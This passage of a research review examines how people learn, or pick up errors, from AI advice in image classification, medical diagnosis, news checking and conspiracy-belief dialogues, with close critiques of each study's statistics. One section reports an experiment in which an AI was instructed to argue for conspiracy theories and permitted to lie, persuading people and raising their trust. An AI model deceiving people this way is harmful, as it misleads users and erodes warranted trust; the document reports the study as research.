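On the final six buildings, the group without AI got 51% right. People who had seen correct explanations got 73%, those who had seen only the AI's answers got 65%, and those who had seen wrong explanations got 63%. The paper calls the difference between correct and wrong explanations significant, but the reported p-value of .085 misses the usual threshold of .05. With 40 people in each group, the experiment suggests, but does not establish, that wrong explanations reduce the benefit of AI help. There is some further evidence from when people described the three styles afterwards, as those who had read wrong explanations scored 55%, compared with 62% for those who had seen only the answers (p = .046).

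The good result for bare answers is surprising after the meal experiments, but the two tasks differ in what people can learn from an answer. A photograph with the correct label is an example of the style, so participants had 12 examples to learn from. They could also open a description of each style while they practised. In the meal task, knowing that one meal has more fat than another does not tell people which ingredient is responsible. A recommendation may therefore teach people a good deal when they can learn from labelled examples, but very little when they need a fact that the answer does not contain.

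Other tests of AI explanations have been less encouraging. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), which also used image classification, explanations considerably improved people's answers while they had the AI but did not notably improve what they could do later. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared learning alone with learning from explanations written by language models or experts. In exploratory analyses, the language models' explanations gave people no advantage, although language models acting as judges had rated them highly. Short explanations by experts did help people who had started out stronger. The researchers attributed the difference to the complexity of the language models' explanations, which the judges had not penalized.

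AI explanations can also come as feedback, the form that worked best without AI in the meal experiments. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) covers 885 people taking online lessons in tutoring. Everyone was told whether their answers were right, and some could also ask for an explanation written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. In two of the seven lessons, those who used the explanations scored higher on the test afterwards, by 0.28 and 0.33 SD, after adjustment for differences between people who asked for them and people who did not. This counts against the idea that people ignore feedback because it comes from an AI. But the learners chose whether to read it, and no adjustment can guarantee that the two groups were otherwise alike.

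## Medical diagnosis: what trainees keep from right and wrong advice

People who learn from an AI's advice may also learn its mistakes. The experiments on meals and exercises measured how many later questions people got right, which does not show whether anyone had learned a particular error. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) tested for this by giving medical students an AI that was always wrong about one kind of case.

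### A mistake that outlasted the AI

The 86 students diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue, each made up of 2,500 dark and light cells in random positions. Some students were instructed that a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and the others were instructed the opposite. Everyone had to get at least five of six practice cases right before going on.

They then classified 60 samples. Half the students saw an AI recommendation, "positive" or "negative", above each picture, with no explanation. The recommendations were right for 50 samples and wrong for all ten that were 40% dark and 60% light. Nobody found out whether their answers were right. Everyone then classified 25 new samples without the AI. Five of these had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so the rule could not be used to classify them.

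| Samples | What the figures show | Students who had the AI | Students who never had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% dark | Errors while the AI was available | 35% | 1% |
| 40% dark | Errors afterwards, without AI | 26% | 1% |
| All others with a right answer | Errors while the AI was available | 0% | 1% |
| All others with a right answer | Errors afterwards, without AI | 0% | 2% |
| Equal numbers | Answers that matched the AI's mistake, without AI | 76% | 39% |

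Most of the harm remained after the AI was removed. Students who had used it still misclassified 26% of the 40% samples, compared with 1% for students who had not. They also made the same mistake on the equal samples, which the AI had never classified for them.

Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, point out that a single change in the students' rule could explain all of this. For some students, a sample was positive if more than half of its cells were dark. The AI called samples positive at 40% dark and negative at 30%, as if the boundary were at about 35%. A student who adopts that boundary will misclassify the 40% samples and call evenly split samples positive, but will find the 60% samples easier because they are now further from the boundary. The slightly lower error rate on the other samples therefore doesn't show that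 the AI taught anyone something useful.

Surprisingly, students adopted this mistake even though they knew the right rule and could apply it almost perfectly. But the disease was fictitious, and apart from the instructions, the AI's answers were the only evidence about it, so some students may have concluded, not unreasonably, that the rule they had been given was incomplete. Trainees in a hospital can look things up, ask a colleague or wait for a biopsy, but their cases are harder, which makes a systematic mistake harder to notice. Vicente and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger in complex decisions for that reason, but their experiment can't show whether it is.

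Their significance tests also treat each student's several answers as independent. The main finding doesn't depend on this, because *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente Holgado and Matute, 2023) had already reported it from three experiments with a similar task, and later work that used each person's average found it again.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

In that later work, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) used the tissue task to test whether a warning would protect people. In the first of three experiments, 175 university students read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were right, or nothing about its accuracy. Working alone afterwards, the students told that 20% were wrong misclassified 7% of the critical samples, compared with 13% for those told that 80% were right and 19% for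 those told nothing, but these differences were not statistically significant. The group told that 20% were wrong did significantly better than the uninformed group only in the second half of the assisted phase.

The second experiment, with 198 people, used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. People who read it made significantly fewer errors on the critical samples over the whole task. In the part without AI, they got roughly 14% wrong, compared with 28% for people who had no warning.

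The third experiment, with 243 people, added a group that read the warning but never used the AI. In the part without AI, this group got 6% of the critical samples wrong. People who had used the AI got 15% wrong if they had been warned and 24% if they had not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group that never used the AI. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly. The warning also made little difference while the AI was available, when the two groups' error rates were 32% and 35%.

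A short warning is probably worth giving, since all three experiments suggest it helps after the AI is gone. But it didn't clearly stop people from extending the AI's mistake to ambiguous samples. In the second experiment, people's answers matched the AI's mistake on 59% of those samples with a warning and 66% without one, a difference that could easily be chance.

The benefit may have been limited partly because people already knew the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who used it said they had noticed errors. On average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%, but people cannot tell from an error rate which answers to reject.

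People also differed widely in how far they adopted the AI's mistake. The unwarned group's mean error rate was 24%, with an SD of 32 percentage points. If everyone had the same 24% chance of getting each of the five samples wrong, luck alone would have produced an SD of about 19 points. The group therefore probably included some people who had largely adopted the AI's rule and others who had ignored it. Those who followed the wrong advice most also tended to rate the AI as more helpful.

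### Feedback and the hidden rule

Telling trainees the right answer after each case might help them learn the right rule. Cabitza and Vicente (2026) tried this with medical students in another simulated diagnosis task, and Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the experiment. Some cases followed diagnostic criteria that the students knew, while others depended on a hidden criterion.

Of the 289 students, 70 saw the AI's advice alone and 94 saw it with information about the AI's confidence. Another 57 got feedback after each case on whether they and the AI had been right. All of them then diagnosed 70 cases without AI.

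| Cases diagnosed without AI | Advice alone | Advice with confidence | Advice with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden rule (30 cases) | 48.0% | 46.2% | 55.8% |
| Known rules (40 cases) | 78.3% | 80.1% | 74.2% |
| All 70 cases | 65.3% | 65.5% | 66.3% |

On the hidden-rule cases, the feedback group did 7.8 percentage points better than the group with advice alone (95% interval 0.5 to 15.1) and 9.6 points better than the group that saw the AI's confidence (3.1 to 16.1). Cabitza and Vicente took this as evidence that students had learned the hidden rule and could apply it without help.

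However, the right answer to every hidden-rule case was "positive", so a student who called every case positive would have got all 30 right without knowing the rule. Feedback may have taught students to spot the hidden sign of disease, or it may only have shown them that they were missing positive cases, which led them to say "positive" more often when in doubt.

The results for the known rules fit that less favourable reading. Compared with the group that had advice alone, the feedback group got about 2.3 more of the 30 hidden-rule cases right but about 1.6 fewer of the 40 known-rule cases, so the groups were almost level overall. This doesn't rule out learning, because students could have picked up the hidden rule and then applied it too widely. Testing for learning would require negative cases that resemble the hidden-rule cases but lack the hidden sign, because students who had learned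 the rule would call those negative.

The reanalysis also has no comparison group of students who practised without AI, so it shows a difference between ways of giving advice, but not whether any of them left students better off than no AI. Cabitza and Vicente assigned students to groups by birth month instead of at random. This probably didn't bias the results, but a causal conclusion depends on that assumption.

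### Novices reading lung scans

The best evidence here that trainees can benefit from an imperfect AI comes from two experiments at a large teaching hospital in China. In *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), 576 medical trainees with no radiology experience learned to judge whether growths in the lung were cancerous. All attended a one-hour lecture, followed by a 25-minute video workshop on ten real cases. They then diagnosed 30 CT scans, half of which showed cancer. Surgery had confirmed the cancers, and three years without significant change had confirmed the benign growths.

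The AI outlined the growth in green, estimated the probability of cancer and listed seven features, such as the growth's volume and composition. It was right on 25 of the 30 scans, and the researchers told its users that it could be wrong.

The first experiment, with 336 trainees, varied whether they had the AI during the workshop, the 30 scans, both or neither. In the second, with 240 trainees, one group lost the AI halfway through the scans. In the workshop, another group used a reduced version that showed the growth and the probability of cancer but not the other features. The table shows how trainees did on scans they diagnosed alone. The last column gives the average gap between a person's confidence and their accuracy, so a lower figure means better calibration.

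| Experiment | Earlier help from AI | Scans diagnosed alone | Accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | All 30 | 67.8% | 13.6 points |
| First | Full version in the workshop | All 30 | 71.0% | 10.2 points |
| Second | None | Last 15 | 77.8% | 9.3 points |
| Second | Full version on the first 15 scans | Last 15 | 87.7% | 6.6 points |
| Second | Reduced version in the workshop | Last 15 | 82.4% | 9.6 points |

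In the first experiment, having the AI in the workshop raised trainees' later accuracy by 3.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 6.3), or about one more correct diagnosis per 30 scans. Having the AI during the scans helped much more, raising accuracy to 75.5% for trainees who had no AI in the workshop and 81.3% for those who did.

Part of that small gain came from trainees becoming less inclined to diagnose cancer after the AI workshop. Because half the scans showed cancer, the paper's figures imply that they correctly cleared about 67% of benign growths, against 57% after the ordinary workshop. They also caught slightly fewer cancers, 75% against 79%, although that drop was not significant. Their ability to tell cancers from benign growths seems to have improved too, from about 0.97 to 1.11 on the signal detection measure, but this is a rough estimate because it uses group averages.

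The second experiment gives stronger evidence of learning. People who had the AI for the first 15 scans did 9.9 points better on the last 15 than people who had never had it (interval 6.0 to 13.8), or about one and a half scans. The group that had used the AI caught more of the cancers, and more of their cancer diagnoses were right. Calling more or fewer scans cancerous would be unlikely to improve both. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better.

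He and colleagues suggest that people who used the AI while working on scans learned more than those in the workshop because they could compare its answer with their own attempt. That is plausible, but this group saw the AI's output on 15 scans and the workshop had only ten cases, so seeing more examples could also explain the difference.

### When the AI gave less information

People who had seen the reduced version in the workshop were still 4.7 points more accurate on the last 15 scans than people without AI (interval 0.7 to 8.6), although their calibration was no better. As with the photographs of buildings, people seem to have learned something from mostly reliable answers attached to examples they could see, even without stated reasons.

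He and colleagues describe this benefit as smaller than that of the full version in their first experiment, but by their accuracy figures it was larger, at 4.7 points against 3.2. The two figures come from different people and different sets of scans, so they don't show that less information is better. A direct comparison would need both versions in one experiment.

It is also doubtful that the AI workshop made people better at catching the AI's mistakes. Among those who had the AI during the scans, people from the AI workshop rejected its right answers less often than people from the ordinary one (15.5% against 22.8%), but the two groups rejected its wrong answers about equally often (65.5% against 66.7%). He and colleagues report an improvement, but only when they count the AI as diagnosing cancer if it gave a probability of 95% or more. By that standard, the AI was wrong on 13 scans instead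 of five. A trainee who saw a probability of 80% and diagnosed cancer would count as having rejected the AI, although they had probably agreed with it.

### Mistakes that colleagues share

If trainees pick up the same mistake from the same AI, asking each other for a second opinion will not catch it. To study this, He and colleagues combined trainees' answers into simulated three-person committees that decided by majority vote. They compared each committee's accuracy with what it would have been if the members' errors had been unrelated.

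In the second experiment, committees of people without AI got 82.1% of the last 15 scans right, 5.2 points below that benchmark. Committees of people who had used the AI on the first 15 scans got 93.2% right, 2.6 points below it. Committees of people who had used the reduced version in the workshop got 86.1% right, 5.8 points below it. The AI workshop also slightly widened the shortfall in the first experiment, from 5.1 to 6.4 points. Workshop training with AI therefore made individuals more accurate but their mistakes slightly more alike. Their committees still did better overall than those without AI.

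### Why one AI taught a mistake and another taught a skill

The AI was right on 83% of cases in both the main tissue experiment and the lung experiments. People gave its wrong answers at fairly similar rates, 35% of the time with the tissue samples and 24% to 35% with the lung scans. Yet one set of trainees afterwards did worse on the cases that mattered, while the other was more accurate overall. Neither the AI's average accuracy nor how often people give its wrong answers predicts what they will learn.

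A more likely explanation is that the tissue AI's errors followed a rule. Students saw it make the same mistake ten times, and people can easily learn a rule that predicts an AI's answers, even if the rule is wrong. He and colleagues do not describe any pattern in the lung AI's five errors. If there was none, people had no wrong rule to learn, and the 25 right answers could still teach them what cancer looks like.

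The trainees also differed in how much they had to learn. The tissue students could already classify nearly every sample correctly, so they had little to gain from the AI's correct advice but could still pick up its error. The novices reading scans were right only about two thirds of the time in the first experiment, so they could learn a good deal from correct advice. Because the tasks differed in both respects, the results don't show which difference mattered more.

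The better outcome with the lung scans also doesn't prove that nobody picked up an error from the AI. An AI can raise overall accuracy while making people worse at judging one unusual type of growth, and a single score for all the scans would not show this. To check, researchers would need to test people on new scans similar to the ones the AI got wrong.

Showing people the correct answers should help most when an AI's errors are regular, because they would repeatedly see it fail on the same kind of case. None of these experiments settles whether it does. The tissue experiments gave no feedback after practice, and the lung experiments do not seem to have given any on the 30 scans. The experiment that did give feedback used a test that can't distinguish learning from a greater readiness to say "positive".

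None of the papers reports testing participants days or weeks later. The students in the tissue experiment worked alone immediately after losing the AI, and the trainees who had it for 15 scans went straight on to 15 without it. People might forget a wrong rule overnight or keep it until a patient's results contradict it, and they might forget a useful skill just as quickly. Vicente and colleagues call for tests after a suitable delay. The participants were also beginners, unlike experienced endoscopists, for example, who have an established skill to lose.

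The tissue and lung experiments compared people who lost an AI after using it repeatedly with people who never had it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call the difference between these groups the *skilling effect*. It can be positive or negative, and most trials are not designed to measure it. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that they reviewed, more than half medical, only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes over repeated use.

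## News checking: a four-week study of AI dialogue

The diagnosis experiments tested people as soon as they lost the AI. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which the same people returned over four weeks to judge whether news items were real or fake, with and without a chatbot's help.

In the study, people were about 21 percentage points more accurate when they used the chatbot, but their accuracy on new items they judged alone just afterwards fell by 15.3 points over the month. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, also fell by 6.8 points, though this fall was not statistically significant. The claim that AI damaged people's judgement rests on the 15.3-point fall, but accuracy before using the chatbot is the better measure of lasting skill.

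### What happened in each session

The researchers recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain through Prolific, an online research platform. Of these, 28 dropped out and 10 failed too many attention checks, which left 67. Each news item was a headline with a picture, taken from MiRAGeNews, a public dataset that mixes real news with pairs made by AI.

The sessions took place in weeks 0, 2 and 4 and each lasted about 40 minutes. Participants first judged four items alone, two real and two fake, and rated their confidence. They then discussed the same items with a GPT-4o chatbot, for up to nine rounds per item, and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items alone. In weeks 2 and 4, they also rejudged two items from the previous session.

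The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people of the truth about each item. It searched the web for the headline and examined the picture for signs of AI generation. It then argued with people who were wrong and supported those who were right.

One participant rated a photograph of wreckage from T.W.A. Flight 800 in a hangar as real with 50% confidence. The chatbot immediately confirmed that it was real and described the crash investigation, and the participant's confidence rose to 100%. Another participant correctly rated an item about the World Economic Forum as fake with 60% confidence, then asked the chatbot who ran the Forum, why its founder had set it up and whether it had political aims. Their confidence rose to 75%, but they never discussed the picture, so the conversation seems unlikely to have helped them spot the next fake.

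### The gain with the chatbot

Accuracy on the discussed items rose by 22.4 points in week 0, 15.3 in week 2 and 26.1 in week 4. People judged the same items before and after each conversation, so differences between items can't explain these gains. Some people might have corrected themselves on a second look without help, but probably not often enough to produce gains this large.

The gain depends on the chatbot being right. The researchers started with 55 randomly chosen items, of which their system judged 89% correctly, and removed the six it misjudged. The study therefore shows how much people gain from good advice, but it can't measure over-reliance.

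Much of the chatbot's accuracy seems to have come from the web search. In a small pilot, it got every item right with both the search results and the picture, but only 43% with the picture alone, counting refusals as failures. The chatbot's instructions also stated that users could not look anything up. If that was also true when people judged new items alone, they lacked the chatbot's best source of evidence. In that case, the test would not have shown whether people had learned the useful skill of looking for other reports of an event.

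### Measuring what people could do alone

The 15.3-point fall comes from a trend line fitted to the judgements people made right after the chatbot sessions. Accuracy fell by about 7.7 points every two weeks. The paper also reports a test described as a direct comparison of week 4 with week 0, but this adds no further evidence. It is the same test in another form, since its F statistic (12.40) is the square of the trend's t statistic (−3.52), apart from rounding. Each person judged four new items per session, so a 15-point fall means that the average person got about 0.6 fewer right.

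People made these judgements minutes after working through four items with a chatbot. They may have been tired, or still inclined to leave the checking to the chatbot. Either could lower their scores without any loss of skill. The test can show what happens when an assistant stops working halfway through a task, but not what people can do on an ordinary day.

The judgements at the start of weeks 2 and 4 are better for that purpose. By then, people had gone two weeks without the study's chatbot, so tiredness from the last session had passed, and the items were new to them. These judgements are close to a test of retention and transfer. They are also closer to everyday life, where people come across a rumour without having just discussed four others with an AI.

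On this measure, accuracy fell by 6.8 points from week 0 to week 4. If the estimate is about as precise as the one for the later judgements, its 95% interval runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 2. This makes a lasting benefit of more than about 2 points unlikely, but it doesn't establish a lasting loss. Trattner describes the result as no detectable improvement.

The two falls differ by 8.5 points, which could easily be chance given how imprecise the estimates are. The results therefore also don't justify concluding that people got worse after using the chatbot but not before.

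MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (2026) reports a decline of 15 points "compared to before the study started", but that figure is measured from the test at the end of the first session, when everyone had already used the chatbot. The decline from before the study was 6.8 points. The MIT Media Lab's own summary, *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, correctly places the 15-point decline "immediately after using AI".

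The claim in the paper's title, that the dialogues did not build lasting skills, therefore has better support than the abstract's conclusion that AI "ultimately degrades long-term misinformation detection abilities". But even the title's claim needs qualifying, because people had discussed only eight items with the chatbot before the first judgements of week 4. The study therefore shows little about what longer practice could teach.

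### Why the fall was in the fakes

Rani and colleagues also analysed real and fake items separately. The table shows their trends as changes over four weeks, with approximate intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| New items judged right after AI use | Change from week 0 to week 4 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −15 points | −24 to −7 |
| Fake | −26 points | −37 to −15 |
| Real | −3 points | −15 to +9 |

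Nearly all of the drop in accuracy was on fake items. The paper describes accuracy on real items as stable, but the interval is wide enough to include a considerable fall or rise. Still, the two trends differ by about 23 points, with an interval of roughly 7 to 39, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

People may have become worse at telling real from fake, or only more inclined to call items real. If half the new items were fake, the figures imply that people called about 11 percentage points more of the new items real in week 4, so their inclination did change. But that change alone should also have raised their accuracy on real items.

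Suppose that people began by getting 70% of real items and 70% of fakes right. Their discrimination, the signal detection measure of how well they tell the two apart, would be 1.05. If they had only become more willing to answer "real", so that they caught 44% of the fakes, they would have got about 88% of the real items right. Their overall accuracy would have dropped by only 4 points, because the gain on real items would have made up for most of the loss on fakes. With the changes Rani and colleagues found, they would get 67% of the real items and 44% of the fakes right. Their discrimination would fall to about 0.29, and their overall accuracy would fall by more than 14 points.

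The starting figure of 70% is an assumption, and a different one would change these numbers. If people already got nearly every real item right, for example, their accuracy on real items could hardly rise. But on a test with equal numbers of real and fake items, a modest shift towards answering "real" usually lowers accuracy only slightly, so it is unlikely to explain the whole fall. More likely, people both leaned towards "real" and became worse at telling these real and fake items apart.

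How well people tell fake photographs from real ones depends on the photographs as well as on their skill. A well-made fake is harder to spot than a clumsy one, even for someone whose skill hasn't changed. A lower score in week 4 is therefore evidence of weaker skill only if the fakes were about as hard to spot as those in week 0.

### Did the chatbot cause it?

The main reason to doubt that the chatbot caused the fall is still that the study had no comparison group. Trattner describes a study of 552 adults that included one by randomly assigning some people to practise checking health claims without AI.

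The choice of items is probably the most serious alternative explanation. If the researchers divided the 49 items evenly over the three sessions, each session had about 16, of which perhaps eight were fake. Two or three unusually convincing fakes in week 4 could noticeably lower accuracy on fakes without changing accuracy on real items, which is the pattern in the table. The paper does not describe swapping item sets between weeks, a precaution Seabrooke and colleagues took in their test of *Bad News*.

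The statistical analysis doesn't solve this problem because it adjusts for differences between people but not between items. If the items differed in difficulty, the intervals above are too narrow. Testing more people on the same fakes would not help much. Researchers would need to use more fakes, or give each fake to some people in week 0 and to others in week 4.

More than a third of the recruits are missing from the results, but the analysis follows the same 67 people throughout, so better participants dropping out can't explain the fall. The finding still may not apply to everyone, because people who stay for three long sessions may be unusually diligent or unusually interested in the payment, which was $8 a session plus a $3 bonus for completing all three.

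Fatigue and boredom are harder to rule out. By week 4, people knew that the new items came after a long conversation and that the session was nearly over. If they paid less attention to the pictures, they might have missed the small flaws that give away a fake and accepted the item as real. This would produce much the same pattern as losing the skill. Guessing fits the results less well, because it should also have lowered accuracy on real items, unless that accuracy was already near 50%.

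People could also have done unusually well on the week 0 test, for example because the task was new and they looked closely, or because the first conversations gave them a brief boost. Part of the later fall would then be a return to normal.

The small amount of AI use is another reason to doubt that people lost a skill. Over the month, they spent about two hours in the study and discussed 12 items. Adults who have judged news for decades are unlikely to forget how in that time, especially as they presumably kept reading news between sessions. A change in effort or expectations is more plausible, and it might disappear once people know they won't have a chatbot. Rani and colleagues call for longer studies of whether people recover after a period without the AI.

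The published figures aren't entirely consistent either. The paper reports 1,512 ratings in each phase, but 67 people judging four items in each of three sessions could give at most 804. The degrees of freedom imply that the main analysis used about 657 judgements, which is plausible because the researchers removed items that people had seen before. The larger count may include another group. Rani, Danry and colleagues' code for *Dialogues with AI and Misinformation Discernment* lists a script for comparing two conditions, but the paper covers only the persuasive chatbot. The guide to the code does not describe the second condition, so it may have been another style of chatbot rather than the missing group without AI.

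### The researchers' explanation

Rani and colleagues think that people learned to trust the AI to check news and became less vigilant themselves. They call this a *dependency paradox* because the help that improves people's answers also weakens their own judgement. The extra readiness to call items real is consistent with lower vigilance, but the study did not measure vigilance directly, and the evidence from the conversations is mixed.

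The researchers counted keywords in the conversations and found that phrases expressing agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% in week 0 to 28.5% in week 4. The keywords included "yes", "okay" and "I see", which people also use to keep a conversation moving. Agreeing with the chatbot was also sensible, since it was nearly always right. People's questions to the AI rose from 15.6% to 19.9% and then fell to 17.6% in week 4, still slightly above the starting level, which doesn't fit well with people becoming steadily more passive.

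Participants also described in writing whether the AI had taught them anything and how they had thought about its replies. The researchers sorted all 67 participants into five groups by how their answers changed. They called 14 people "Dependency Developers" because their answers became more passive. One wrote in week 4 that the chatbot had checked the sources for them, "so I was fairly passive in this process". But the paper also uses this participant's remark as an example of "Growing Skeptics", people who became more critical of the AI, so at least some of the boundaries between the groups are unclear.

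Another 18 people, the "Progressive Learners", came to believe that the AI was teaching them. The paper concludes that they felt more capable while getting worse. This would fit the evidence that learners often misjudge their own learning, but the fall in accuracy is an average for the whole sample, so it doesn't show that these 18 people got worse.

### Asking questions and giving the answer

The most hopeful finding concerns how the chatbot talked to people. The researchers used a language model to label 21 kinds of conversational move, such as asking what the person already knew. They then calculated how strongly each move correlated with accuracy on fake items, both while people used the AI and when they judged new items alone afterwards. The table shows some of the results. The percentages in the paper imply that each correlation is based on only 48 conversations or sets of conversations.

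| What the chatbot did | Present in, out of 48 | Correlation with accuracy using AI | Correlation with accuracy alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked guiding questions | 40 | −0.18 | 0.29 |
| Followed up on the person's answers | 44 | −0.12 | 0.19 |
| Asked about flaws in the image | 11 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Asked what the person already knew | 33 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Asked how confident the person was | 21 | −0.11 | −0.42 |

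When the chatbot asked guiding questions, such as which details the person could verify, people tended to give slightly worse answers during the conversation and better ones later. Practice that makes people do more of the work often has this pattern, as in the memory experiments on mixed practice. According to the MIT Media Lab summary, which gives no figure for this, people also tended to do worse later when the chatbot gave away the answer immediately or mainly presented facts for them to accept. Valdemar Danry, one of the lead researchers, told MIT News that AIs that "tell" are more likely to foster reliance, while those that "ask" are better at getting people to learn.

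This advice is reasonable, but the correlations support it only weakly. With 48 cases, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.29 runs from about 0.01 to 0.53, and when researchers test many moves, a few will look promising by chance. The chatbot asked guiding questions in all but eight cases, so the result also depends heavily on those eight. Only four cases lacked follow-up questions.

The strongest correlation in the table is the negative one for asking about confidence. It is less likely than the others to be due to chance, but hard to interpret. In the published examples, the chatbot began every conversation by asking for a confidence rating, yet the language model found this move in fewer than half the cases. The model may have been detecting something else, such as further questions to people who seemed unsure. Those people might have done badly later whatever the chatbot asked them.

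The same problem affects every row, because the chatbot chose its moves partly in response to the person. Someone who wrote thoughtful replies gave it more to follow up on, and might have been better at spotting fakes anyway. Some items may also have prompted more questions than others. To find out whether people learn more from being asked than from being told, researchers would have to randomly assign them to one kind of chatbot or the other, then later test both groups on the same new items without the chatbot. Rani and colleagues propose comparing teaching styles, including Socratic questioning, in future work.

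## Dialogues that correct one false belief

Rani and colleagues adapted their chatbot's instructions from an experiment with the narrower aim of changing each person's mind about one conspiracy theory. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that a conversation of about eight minutes weakened people's belief in the theory for at least two months. The news study found no lasting gain in skill at spotting new fakes. The two results are compatible, because keeping a corrected belief is much easier than keeping a skill.

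Suppose an AI tells someone that brain scans show activity throughout the brain, and they stop believing that people use only 10% of it. Two months later, they can still give the right answer if they remember the conclusion but have forgotten the reasons. To use a fact-checking skill, they would have to notice that a new claim needs checking, remember how to check it and then do so. The fact about brain scans won't help them judge whether body language reveals lying.

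### Arguing against a conspiracy theory

Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated how likely it was to be true from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of two conversations with the AI, each three rounds long. In one, the AI received the person's reasons and tried to refute them. In the other, it talked about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats.

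In the first experiment, with 774 people, belief fell 16.8 points more after the debunking conversation than after the neutral one (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7). In a second, larger experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. Belief dropped by about a fifth of its starting level in both, so most people became less sure of their theory without giving it up. In the first experiment, 27% of the debunking group finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the neutral group. Among people who said the theory was extremely important to their worldview, the effect was only about 6 points.

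The researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after 10 days and two months. Between the end of the conversation and the two-month follow-up, belief changed by an estimated 0.03 points, with an interval of about 2 points either way, so any average return toward the original belief was probably small. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

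Belief in other conspiracy theories also fell. Participants had rated 15 well-known theories at the start. Their belief in the theories they had leaned towards believing, other than the one they discussed, dropped by 9.4 points after the debunking conversation and 3.3 points after the neutral one. A difference of about 5 points remained after two months.

This is good evidence that correcting one belief can weaken others, but not that people had learned to assess conspiracy theories. All 15 theories were false, so participants may just have become more likely to give any conspiracy theory a low rating. A better test would measure belief in true conspiracies that nobody discussed. A few participants (1.2%) chose to discuss a true one, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. The AI did not significantly reduce their belief, but this shows very little because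 the interval ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

### What made the conversations work

The same three researchers then tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people to find out which part of it reduced belief (*Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025). Belief still fell when the AI announced that it wanted to change the person's mind, when it kept its answers short, and when it gave facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the AI tried to persuade people without offering any counter-evidence.

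*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with 955 people on whether the messenger matters. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that belief changed whether people thought the AI was a machine or a person, so they were probably not just deferring to a machine.

But people can respond to evidence without judging it well. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. They instructed the AI to argue against the theory with some people and for it with others, and allowed it to lie. The AI changed average belief substantially in both directions, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective than arguing for it. People who heard the case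 for the conspiracy also rated the AI as more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards, than people who heard the case against it.

These people may have reasoned quite sensibly from what the AI told them, since a short chat gave them little chance to find out which of its facts were false. A later correction reversed the effect. When the researchers told the AI to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracies. This protection came from restricting the AI, not from any skill in the people it talked to. In the original experiments the AI was reliable. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims as true and one as misleading.

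### Corrections and repeat experiments

In 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern about the 2024 paper, which it had published. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the screening rules in the manuscript did not match those in the published analysis, and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. The researchers posted corrected files that September as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The corrected samples are slightly smaller, with 748 people in the first experiment instead of 774. The accompanying summary still reports a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months, though the exact estimates from 2024 may have shifted a little.

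Other experiments make it unlikely that these errors produced the main effect. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. Conversations with an AI reduced their confidence in those claims more than a neutral conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues extended the method to antisemitic beliefs, which have a much longer history. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* applied it to theories about the July 2024 attempt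 on Donald Trump's life when they were only days old.

The researchers also put the chatbot on a public website. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) reports that, among visitors who finished a conversation and shared their data, 61% became less certain of their theory and 17% became more certain. These results add little to the experiments because there was no comparison group, most of the visitors were highly educated Democrats, and some were probably joking.

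### Psychology myths over two months

Conspiracy theories often support one another, since a person who thinks the government hid one plot may find the next more plausible, but myths about psychology are more isolated. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) tested whether a conversation could correct these myths too. Their 375 participants rated 16 false statements, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Each then explained why they believed the statement they had rated highest.

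One group discussed that statement with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against it over three rounds. A second group read a textbook-style passage of about the same length on the same subject. A third group chatted with the AI about health care, pets or firefighters. The table shows the average belief in the chosen statement among the 311 people who answered all four times.

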